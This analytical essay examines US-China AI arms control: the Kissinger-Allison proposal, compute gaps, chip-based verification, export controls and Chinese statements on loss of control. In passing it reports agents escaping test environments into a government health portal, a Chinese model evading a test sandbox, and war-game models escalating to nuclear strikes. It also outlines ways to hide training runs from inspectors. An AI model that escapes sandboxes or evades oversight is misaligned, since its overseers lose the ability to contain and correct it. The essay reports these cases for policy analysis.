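Kissinger and Allison treat the companies gently. They credit the leading firms with recognizing a responsibility to the country and to humanity, and they praise the voluntary pledge that seven of them made at the White House in July 2023. They directly ask the firms only for self-study. The seminar may have influenced this approach, since every member Allison names had held a senior post at a technology company. But Kissinger and Allison also call for mandatory testing, which goes further than a pledge and would have applied to firms that some of those members had founded or worked for.

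None of the recommendations would set limits on AI. Kissinger and Allison don't name any capability that the two countries should leave undeveloped or a size of training run that should trigger inspection, and they don't suggest how either government could check on the other. The closest they come is the assessment of computing power, which is meant to inform American rules. They also don't discuss what China might want in return. Washington was already restricting the sale of advanced chips to China, and Beijing would almost certainly have raised that in talks about AI.

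Kissinger and Allison left the limits open, which fit Kissinger's view that rivals learn what to restrain by talking. A detailed treaty proposal in October 2023 would have been guesswork. But they also said that restraints had to come within a few years, and a private conversation between two presidents would leave most of the negotiating still to be done. The essay makes a good case for starting talks but a much weaker case that they would produce arms control in time.

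### Allison's case after Kissinger

Biden and Xi did discuss AI in San Francisco. After Kissinger's death, Allison wrote that the outcome had given his former teacher "some satisfaction".

Allison returned to the argument in October 2024 in *The National Insecurity of AI*, his paper for the Aspen Institute. He was replying to the many American strategists who thought it futile to discuss AI risks with China, and he drew on the history of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each most wanted to be the only country with the bomb. Their second choice was for only the two of them to have it, and their third was for a small group to have it. Once the American monopoly was gone, both governments therefore wanted the number to stay at two, however much they hated each other. He made a similar point about permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons. After both sides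 had the bomb, Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had these locks too.

If Washington and Beijing rank their choices in AI the same way, both should want to keep the most dangerous systems from spreading. China's conduct gives some reason to doubt that Beijing does. Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Ylli Bajraktari, who led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and now runs a think tank on technological competition, described the rapid global spread of these models as Chinese strategy, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Beijing may not regard them as dangerous enough to hold back. Even so, it is not yet acting like a government whose second choice is for only China and the United States to have the most dangerous systems.

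In the Aspen paper, Allison also conceded more than he had in the essay with Kissinger. He now called the differences between AI and nuclear weapons "more salient" than the similarities, and wrote that nobody knew how likely the worst risks were or what to do about them. He called nationalizing the leading AI companies "sheer fantasy" in the America of 2024. Unless there was a catastrophe, he doubted that Washington would do any better at limiting AI over the next decade than it had at limiting social media companies. That doubt is a serious problem for his own proposal, because a president who cannot limit American AI companies cannot promise Xi that they will respect a limit. Allison did not address this problem or repeat the call for a national commission and mandatory tests, which he and Kissinger had offered as a solution.

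Allison was more specific a month later, on stage at Harvard with Schmidt. According to Russia Matters, both men called for international agreements to ban weapons that make their own decisions, and for strict human control of AI systems that can improve themselves. Allison also warned that a country with a lead in artificial general intelligence could use it to pull further ahead. A rival that feared falling behind for good might then strike first. Four months later, Schmidt and his co-authors proposed basing stability on a similar threat.

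Allison has since given long interviews about China that leave AI out. In *Harvard's Graham Allison on the second Trump administration* (Mecklin, 2025), he summed up the state of the world in three numbers: 80 years without a war between great powers, 80 years without the use of a nuclear weapon in war, and only nine countries that have one. He thought Trump's best chance of a Nobel Peace Prize was a partnership with Xi. *Graham Allison Sees 'Mutual Deterrence' Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations* (Xu, 2026) reported similar remarks from Davos in January 2026. By then Allison was applying the language of deterrence to trade. Trump had raised tariffs, Xi had tightened the supply of rare earths, and each had found that the other could do serious harm. Allison also wanted the two governments to talk privately and continuously, and cited the Cold War hotline, but he was most concerned about a misunderstanding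 over Taiwan.

These omissions don't show that Allison has changed his mind about AI. Mecklin did not ask him about it, and in October 2026 Allison moderated the Harvard forum on the AI race at which Bajraktari spoke. The other speaker was Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser. Three years after the essay, the United States and China were still the only AI superpowers, and Sullivan put the American lead at about six months. The Harvard Crimson reported that he did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", though he expected the two countries to negotiate eventually.

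## Does the comparison with nuclear arms control hold?

Kissinger and Allison's case depends on three claims: that no great power gives up a technology its rival might use against it, that only two countries matter at the frontier of AI, and that AI is too hard to observe for the kind of checks that made missile limits possible. The first claim has an exception that Kissinger himself helped bring about.

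### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons and would never use them, even in retaliation. The armed forces would destroy their stocks, and research would continue only for defensive purposes such as vaccines. Three months later Nixon extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Kissinger, as national security adviser, had ordered the review that led to the decision.

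That appears to contradict the claim in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that no great power has ever done such a thing. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could make these weapons, and Nixon asked for nothing in return. Such restraint is unusual, though. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that countries rarely held back unilaterally.

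The essay's defenders have two good replies. First, the United States developed biological weapons before renouncing them. It started its program in 1943 and ended it 26 years later, knowing quite well what it was losing. Second, it gave up little, because germs act slowly, drift with the wind and may infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. It also had a reason to discredit germ warfare, which might have given poorer countries a cheap substitute for the bomb.

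Lamberth and Scharre find the same pattern with chemical and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, yet most governments have renounced chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains unattainable, because nuclear weapons are much more useful to the states that have them. They conclude that arms control works mostly for weapons that are not especially valuable.

The 1969 decision shows that great powers do sometimes give up a technology, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that they don't give up one they believe they can't do without. They almost certainly see AI as a whole that way, since it promises economic growth as well as military power. They may see some uses of it differently. For example, an AI system that helps amateurs design a pathogen is of little use to an army that already has missiles, and it endangers every country.

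What followed was less encouraging. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons program in history, part of it inside a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility.

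This deception did little harm to US security because the United States still had its nuclear deterrent. A government that gave up an AI capability while its rival secretly pursued it might have no comparable protection. Biopreparat also shows how well a civilian industry can hide a weapons program when both use the same equipment. AI poses a similar problem, since the same data center can serve paying customers or train a forbidden model.

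### Are there still only two AI superpowers?

The comparison holds for training the best models, where Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* still puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. But the gap between the two countries has changed since 2023, and the size of the change depends on the measure used.

Chinese models have almost caught up with American ones on general tests of ability. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American models led the best Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, depending on the test, and by 2.7 percent in the 2026 edition of the index. The index, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), warns that people increasingly question how reliable such tests are.

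By Epoch AI's count, American companies have made every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The China analyst Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026. Some Chinese models have caught up faster. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, took 93 days to match one of the closed American models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), though it still trailed the best of them by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

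A test of one dangerous ability, hacking, gave a different result. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, and published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). This comparison is more relevant to arms control because governments would want to limit abilities such as hacking much more than general skill at mathematics or office work.

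The gap in compute is wider still. Wang puts US capacity at about seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine times. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated for Epoch AI that its working chips equal 81,000 Nvidia H100s, which analysts use as a common unit. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

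China's main shortage is chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) put China's data centers of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts and America's at 56, little more than twice as much. But Huawei makes fewer and slower chips than Nvidia, and in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected it to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power. The shortage affected Moonshot, which stopped taking new subscribers within three days of launching Kimi K3 because it could not serve them, according to Krywko (2026) in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

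American and Chinese models are nearly equal, but the United States has far more chips. This makes bargaining difficult, because the choice of what to limit determines which side loses. A freeze on the number of chips would hold China at perhaps a ninth of American capacity, while a cap on the size of training runs would stop American companies from using their biggest advantage. Negotiators have dealt with a similar mismatch before. In the 1972 missile agreement, the United States let the Soviet Union keep more launchers, partly because the American side had more bombers and was fitting several warheads to each missile.

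Parrack argues that the United States has room to make concessions. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American company could therefore slow down, keep pace with China using a fraction of its chips, and devote the rest to safety and security. The argument assumes that China doesn't get the chips some other way and can't steal the models. Parrack concedes that American companies are not on course to secure themselves against theft by a foreign state.

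Kissinger and Allison also hoped that two superpowers could keep the most dangerous systems away from everyone else. Open-weight models have greatly weakened this part of the case. Epoch AI found that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by only four months since January 2026. Krywko reported that Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights ten days after unveiling it.

A state that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge, and inspectors can watch for both materials. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the finished product. Running it for many users still takes a lot of chips, but governments cannot recall the copies by treaty. Washington and Beijing could agree on what models companies may train and whether they may publish them, but they would have to do so before the models are published. Beijing would also have to restrain companies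 that now gain customers by giving their models away.

### Counting chips instead of software

Nuclear inspectors have good instruments for checking compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off. Trained experts from either country could repeat the measurement and get the same answer.

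Fujimoto and Benz point out that no such measurement exists for an AI model. Researchers are trying to work out what goes on inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Fujimoto and Benz are right about the models, but an inspector checking a cap on training needs to know only how many chips ran and for how long. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the advanced ones. Large training runs use tens of thousands of them, packed into buildings that need a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat the operator must remove.

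Cottier and Bye used the heat to estimate Horinger's size from commercial satellite pictures. They worked in steps:

1. They counted the cooling units on and around each building and noted their type and size. The buildings in one of the site's three zones had very few, so Cottier and Bye ruled them out as homes for powerful AI chips.
2. From the cooling units they estimated how much heat each remaining building could shed, and from that how much power its computers could draw. Four buildings came to 286 megawatts.
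3. They looked for signs of use. Water vapor rose above one cooling tower, and colored "ghosts" in another image showed that fans were turning. They judged that three of the four buildings were running.
4. From Huawei's estimated sales they worked out which chips the company would have had available when each building opened, and converted these into H100s.

Cottier and Bye made this estimate as outsiders with no access to the site, and intelligence services have better images and other sources. Still, the estimate was rough, as they give a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000.

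### What a limit would look like from outside

Suppose the two governments capped training runs at 5×10²⁶ operations, counting every addition and multiplication that the chips perform. Suppose also that each chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations per second, which is about 40 percent of what an H100 can do at its peak. The number of chips needed for a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, is

5×10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴ × 8.64×10⁶) ≈ 145,000.

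Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that site's power at 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents. A run of this size on Huawei chips would be hard to hide, because at the same ratio it would need about 300 megawatts, slightly more than Cottier and Bye's estimate for all four AI buildings at Horinger.

Horinger in its current state would need about 179 days to complete the run. But because its chips are uncertain, it might need anywhere from 103 to 402 days, so a rival relying on satellite images could not be sure whether it could finish within a year. Colossus 2 would need only 13 days. As data centers grow, a run of any fixed size takes less time, and inspectors who visited a site as large as Colossus 2 once a year, or even once a month, could miss the run.

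A determined cheat could also make the run much harder to detect. In the table, each row adds one change to the row above it. The chips are H100s or their equivalent, and the power figures again assume Huawei hardware.

| Change | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 days | 145,000 | 300 megawatts |
| Take 300 days over it | 48,000 | 100 megawatts |
| Find training methods that need half the operations | 24,000 | 50 megawatts |
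| Spread the work over ten sites | 2,400 at each | 5 megawatts at each |

Better algorithms are the hardest of these changes to police, because they leave no physical trace. They also make a fixed cap less strict over time, even for countries that obey it. Once training methods are twice as efficient, a run just under the cap produces a model that would earlier have needed 10²⁷ operations. The two governments would have to keep lowering the cap and agree each time on how much the methods had improved.

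Older chips use more power for the same work, which makes them easier to spot, but companies already own large numbers of them. According to Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. The original 100-day run would take about 190,000 of the 910C, roughly a fifth of those sold. Inspectors would need a reliable list of existing chips before a count of new ones would be much use.

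It is unclear how widely a company could spread out a frontier training run, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and distance slows that exchange. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, by the data-center contractor Introl, describes a Chinese network, opened in December 2025, that joins 40 cities and supposedly reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single site. This is a promotional claim about a network, and it doesn't show that anyone has trained a leading model this way. But engineers are working on the problem, and a treaty would give them another reason to solve it.

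According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad in 2026. That is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. Washington can probably watch these chips more easily than any others Chinese companies use, because it can ask the cloud providers who their customers are.

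Even a perfect count of a country's compute would show only what the country could do with it. A data center that answers customers' questions looks much like one that trains a model, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute unless providers identify their customers. Outsiders have also had trouble measuring the total. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data-center capacity differed by a factor of 15, and they made their own estimate by tracking more than 1,000 facilities individually.

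In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper of July 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent methods for observing how computing capacity is used as well as how much exists. One builds security features into the chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to them, and three depend on people, for instance through whistleblower protection programs. They thought states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale AI, but many of the devices had not yet been built or seriously tested.

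Cheating is also difficult. A run that takes 300 days may be out of date when it finishes, and hundreds of engineers would have to keep it secret. A secret run is only useful if it exceeds the cap, since anyone may train up to the cap openly. A run ten times the cap, using the same tricks, would need 24,000 chips and 50 megawatts at each of ten sites. Under the missile treaties, Washington aimed to detect violations large enough to matter while there was still time to respond, and did not expect to catch every small breach. Training limits could probably meet that standard today for very large runs, if both sides declared their chips and let inspectors in, but not for small runs that use clever methods. Better algorithms will keep making dangerous abilities achievable with such small runs.

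Kissinger and Allison were therefore too pessimistic about whether anyone can count AI. But watching each other from space, the simplest form of Cold War verification, would not be enough. China and the United States would both have to let foreigners, or foreign devices, into their data centers.

### Can Washington deny China chips and ask for its help?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. A month after the essay appeared, The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), called these restrictions the weak point of Kissinger and Allison's plan. The two men wanted Beijing to help build a system to keep dangerous AI from spreading, while Washington was trying to keep advanced AI from Beijing. ASPI's commentators thought China was unlikely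 to agree.

Containment can mean denying a rival key technology, as in the Cold War, or containing the technology itself, as people have mostly done with chemical and biological weapons. Mustafa Suleyman, a member of Kissinger and Allison's seminar, uses the word in the second sense. Containing AI itself requires China's cooperation, which denying China technology makes harder to get. ASPI's commentators suggested starting with the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons. But China is not a member, so this would sidestep the problem of getting its cooperation.

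Beijing seems to see the matter this way. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, had warned that AI safety talks might be another attempt to contain the country's rise. China also struck back in July 2023 by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Strategic Stalemates*, treat the US controls and China's curbs on minerals as parts of one stalemate.

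The Cold War record does not settle whether the United States can restrict chip exports to China and still reach an AI agreement with it. From 1949 the United States and its allies jointly restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc, including advanced computers. They kept the embargo in place through every missile negotiation, and the Soviet Union still signed agreements. However, by 1972 it already had the missiles under negotiation, and the embargo could not take them away. The chip controls, by contrast, keep China from getting what an AI agreement would limit.

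Salib and Goldstein (2026) reverse the objection in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not agree to slow down if that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten to throttle China's AI development to obtain a deal that slows both countries. On this view, the controls are something to trade. If Washington lifted them first, China could hope to win the race and would have little reason to slow down. The controls have also been in force for four years, so most of the diplomatic damage is already done.

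The controls' value in a negotiation depends on how badly China wants the chips. It has good reason to want them, by the Council on Foreign Relations' calculation that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, exported in 2026, would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Yet after Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* noted that the Chinese government had not yet approved imports and was telling its companies to run their models on Chinese chips. A government that puts self-sufficiency first may not concede much for access that Washington could cut off again. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

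Thorbecke rejects this kind of bargaining and wants safety talks kept apart from the economic contest, so that neither side can use them to win concessions on trade. Separate talks would suit an exchange of information, in which neither side gives up much. They would not work for a limit on training, because a limit on training is a limit on compute, and no negotiator could discuss China's compute without mentioning the chip controls. Salib and Goldstein have the better argument about limits, provided that Washington is willing to relax the controls in return. If Beijing believes the controls will stay whatever it signs, they give it no reason to sign. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Washington had still not decided as of December 2026 whether to bargain over the controls or enforce them strictly, and was likely to do some of each.

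The controls also make verification harder. Chips that Nvidia sells openly leave a trail of invoices and shipments, but the controls encourage smuggling and domestic production in China, and chips from those sources are harder to trace. Wired-Gov describes a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, that would require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorized places. The technology for doing this could also help verify an agreement, although China would have good reason to distrust a device that Washington had required in order to keep chips out of China.

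### The case for narrow limits

Lamberth and Scharre think that military AI is too useful and too widely available to ban altogether, but that governments could ban particular uses if the bans were clear and verifiable. On their account, a state weighs a weapon's military value against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilizing it seems. Bullets that leave glass in the body are easy to give up because they are cruel and give an army no special advantage. A use of AI would be similarly easy to give up if it frightened commanders more than it helped them.

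The obvious candidate for an agreement is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe war games in which researchers cast five language models as national leaders. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. Later tests on 12 newer models gave similar results, and better reasoning did not fix the problem. These were simulations with commercial chatbots, so they are weak evidence of how often a military system would do the same. But no commander wants a weapon that might start a war unprompted, so Washington and Beijing have the same reason to keep people in charge.

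The limits that states would accept most readily are often the hardest to check. Whether a person must approve a launch depends on software and procedure, which satellites can't observe. A huge training run is much easier to detect, but states refuse to give up the kind of advantage it could bring. A narrow rule can survive without inspectors if each side would follow it anyway, so it is worth having, but it would do little to slow the race to build more capable models.

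Even a narrow rule can fail by accident. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German crews strayed off course and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. A promise between the US and China not to attack each other's networks with AI could fail in the same way. Parrack recounts that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and got into a private Australian government health portal, among other places. Australia is an American ally and could accept that nobody had ordered the intrusion. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe the same explanation.

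## What did Musk say Chinese officials told him, and does the record support it?

Even a narrow agreement on AI depends on China's leaders believing that it endangers them too. Kissinger and Allison offered little evidence that they do. Elon Musk, however, claimed to have warned China's senior leaders about superintelligence in person, and he thought they had taken the warning seriously.

### Forty-four hours in China

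Musk landed in Beijing on 30 May 2023 and left Shanghai on the morning of 1 June. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* reconstructed the visit from official readouts and sightings on Chinese social media. He met Qin Gang, then foreign minister, on the first day, the ministers of commerce and industry on the second, and Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, on the third. He also dined with the head of CATL, which supplies Tesla's batteries, and visited Tesla's Shanghai factory.

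The most senior official Musk is said to have met was Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who ranks sixth in the Party. According to The Hindu's *Elon Musk says China will initiate AI regulations* (2023), only one unnamed source told Reuters about that meeting, and neither Musk nor the Chinese government made it public.

Musk first described the talks on 5 June, in a live audio broadcast on Twitter with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then a presidential candidate. IndustryWeek's *Musk Says China Detailed Plans to Regulate AI* reports him saying he had told Chinese officials that an overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence developed in China would be "a risk to the sovereignty of the Chinese government". "And I think they took that concern to heart," he added. He also understood from the conversations that China would be "initiating AI regulation".

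Musk went further on 12 July, in a broadcast with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. Butts reports in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’* that Musk described his own views as "kind of pro-China" and thought Beijing would help to write international rules, as a member of "team humanity". Musk thought his warning had resonated because "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence".

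Musk claimed that the officials took his warning seriously, that China would regulate AI, and that it would cooperate with other countries. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

### Did the officials take it to heart?

Musk did not say which official he warned or what anyone answered. He qualified the claim with "I think," presenting it as his own inference, and Tesla published no account of the meetings.

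The Chinese accounts offer little support for Musk's account. The foreign ministry reported that he opposed decoupling the US and Chinese economies, which he compared to conjoined twins. Other official channels reported his praise for China's "vitality and promise". Neither MIT Technology Review nor the Agence France-Presse report in IndustryWeek mentions AI in describing what the Chinese side published. But such readouts are selective, and there is none for the meeting with Ding.

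Ding later spoke about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, where he said that a driver cannot step on the accelerator with confidence if the brakes are not under control. The remark is consistent with his having listened to Musk, but he could also have made it after briefings from his own advisers over the intervening year and a half.

The argument Musk says he made is easier to judge than the conversation. It was well chosen because it relied only on Party leaders' desire to stay in power, which a machine they could not switch off would threaten. They did not have to care about humanity in general to accept it.

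However, a Chinese leader could accept the argument and still not want to hold back. If he trusted Chinese engineers to keep the system obedient, he would conclude that the Party should supervise its AI companies closely while they pressed ahead. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) described roughly this policy in October 2025. In its analysis, Beijing wants frontier breakthroughs to secure sovereign control of general AI, and wants to bind the resulting models to the Party-state.

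Musk's argument also leaves out American AI development. A superintelligence built in California could threaten the Party too, so a Chinese leader who fully believed Musk might still decide to race unless he was sure the United States would also stop.

### Rules that were already in draft

Musk was right that China would regulate AI, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had already published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, seven weeks before he arrived. Goldkorn (2023), in *Editor’s note for June 6, 2023*, concluded that Musk was unaware of them and had fallen for an old Beijing trick of flattering foreigners with "access" to the leadership's thinking. A kinder explanation is that officials told him the draft would soon become binding. The CAC issued the final version on 13 July, the day after his broadcast with the congressmen.

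The draft also mostly addressed concerns other than the danger Musk had described. It required companies to submit their systems for a security assessment before offering them to the public, and to ensure that the systems' output reflected "core socialist values" and did not undermine national unity. Meyer (2023), in *China's strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots*, called these more or less the same rules the Party applies to the internet.

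This is content control, which is a different concern from losing control of AI. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre may pass the political test, but a regulator can't tell from that whether the underlying model would copy itself to another server to avoid being shut down. Still, a government that already inspects models before release could add tests for dangerous abilities more easily than one that inspects nothing.

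Meyer also thought the draft undercut an objection to the six-month pause that Musk supported. Schmidt and others had said a pause would only help China, but Beijing was imposing limits that would probably slow its own companies. The point was fair in April 2023, but by 2026 Chinese models had nearly caught up on general tests, so the rules evidently did not hold the companies back for long.

### What Chinese authorities have said about losing control

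Better evidence of official concern came after Musk's trip. The table lists the main Chinese statements on human control of AI. Those from 2024 to July 2026 come from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

| Date | Statement | What it says about control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from an expert committee under the science ministry | AI must always remain under human control |
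| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international rules | Repeats the phrase and asks developers to make AI easier to explain and predict |
| September 2024 | AI safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Expanded version of the framework | AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence first; adds "preventing loss of control" as a principle |
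| May 2026 | Joint guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision | Developers should be better able to detect and block improper behavior, and users should keep the final decision |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| November 2026 | Article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival |

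Chinese officials had been using Xi's phrase since before Musk's trip, so his words were less of a departure than they may look. The 2024 framework is stronger evidence. It describes, step by step, how people might lose control of AI, and researchers in San Francisco and London worry about the same steps. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle added in 2025 was meant to guard against risks to human survival. But the frameworks are guidance and, unlike the 2023 generative AI rules, don't bind companies.

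Nothing connects any of this to Musk. The 2024 framework came out more than a year after his visit, and China has its own scientists who make the same case. One of them, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told People's Daily (2026), the Party's newspaper, that companies' current method of teaching models human values may well fail on a superintelligence. He wanted countries to avoid an arms race and set up an effective international body, and he preferred a slightly slower pace to a catastrophe. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran excerpts in English under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

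When Chinese officials talk about AI risk, they sometimes mean the risk from American AI. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced US models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. That fear gives him good reason to want stronger Chinese models and better defenses, but he may have no interest in a limit that both countries accept.

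Recent events have made loss of control less hypothetical for Beijing. The Straits Times notes that in August 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. American models had done similar things before.

### An "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

The strongest wording appeared in *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, a *Qiushi* article signed Qing Yuan and published on 16 November 2026. The article said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an intelligence explosion (*zhineng baofa*), AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. In English, the term usually means a rapid process in which AI systems design ever better successors.

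jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk yet in so authoritative an outlet. It was not a slip, since the journal's website repeated the whole passage on 27 November.

There are good reasons to doubt that it marks a change of policy, though. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers also understand *baofa* as a looser "burst" of intelligence, which would not imply machines improving themselves. The warning is one sentence in a long article that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and poor countries' lack of computing power. The author blames "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, for repeated export controls that have eroded the trust needed for joint risk assessments.

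The remedies are also much milder than the warning. A companion article on *Qiushi*'s website (2026) calls for research on safety technology, red lines, and room for industry to experiment. It suggests that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It does not call for slowing AI development. An author who believed extinction was a near-term danger would probably not start with these subjects, though one who thought a direct agreement with Washington was out of reach might.

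Other official writing of 2026 treats speed as a goal in its own right. In May, Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a state research academy, wrote in *Qiushi* that Xi regards faster AI development as a strategic question for China. In July, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. A *Qiushi* website commentary (2026) on that remark warned that "stability without speed is stagnation". It listed biased algorithms, narrow information feeds and misuse of data as risks of AI, but not loss of control. Zhang Hongshi (2026) of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, writing in the *People's Daily* on 1 December, two weeks after the *Qiushi* article, did mention systems going out of control, but only as one item in a list, and did not mention human survival.

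Chinese companies seem less worried than the author in the Party's journal, *Qiushi*. According to jacquesthibs, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, "a very plain idea". If that author did mean an intelligence explosion in the English sense, Chinese companies are openly working toward one and the government has not told them to stop.

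Musk's claim that Chinese leaders are concerned about this risk has become easier to believe since 2023, because Chinese authorities have described loss of control in detail and have begun to write rules for AI agents that refer to it. But they have not accepted that it is a reason to build more slowly.

### Cooperation, on whose terms?

The claim that Beijing would cooperate drew the quickest official response. On 13 July 2023, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin about Musk's remarks, and Wang said China was willing to strengthen communication on AI security. He wanted an international mechanism with "universal participation" and standards based on broad consensus, according to TechCentral.

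This supports Musk in general terms. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration that November, along with the United States and 26 other governments, and so acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Chinese experts had been talking to Americans long before Musk's visit. CISS (2026), Tsinghua University's security center, reports holding 14 rounds of talks with Brookings since October 2019.

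But most American advocates had something very different in mind from "universal participation". Kissinger and Allison wanted to start with two presidents and a few advanced countries, whereas China's formula gives every country a say, including many that mainly want access to the technology. The Global AI Governance Initiative also objects to exclusive groups and to technological barriers, by which Beijing means measures such as the US chip controls. Beijing was offering to cooperate on terms that would have required Washington to reconsider its main policy on Chinese AI.

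### What Musk had to gain

Musk had an obvious reason to tell Americans that China's leaders are responsible people, because he had a large business there to protect. MIT Technology Review notes that Tesla's Shanghai factory made more than half the cars the company sold worldwide in 2022 and that China was its second-largest market. Local officials had helped the factory reopen during the city's lockdown that year. Musk also had tensions with Beijing to ease, because it worried about Starlink, his satellite internet service, which Ukraine was using in its war with Russia.

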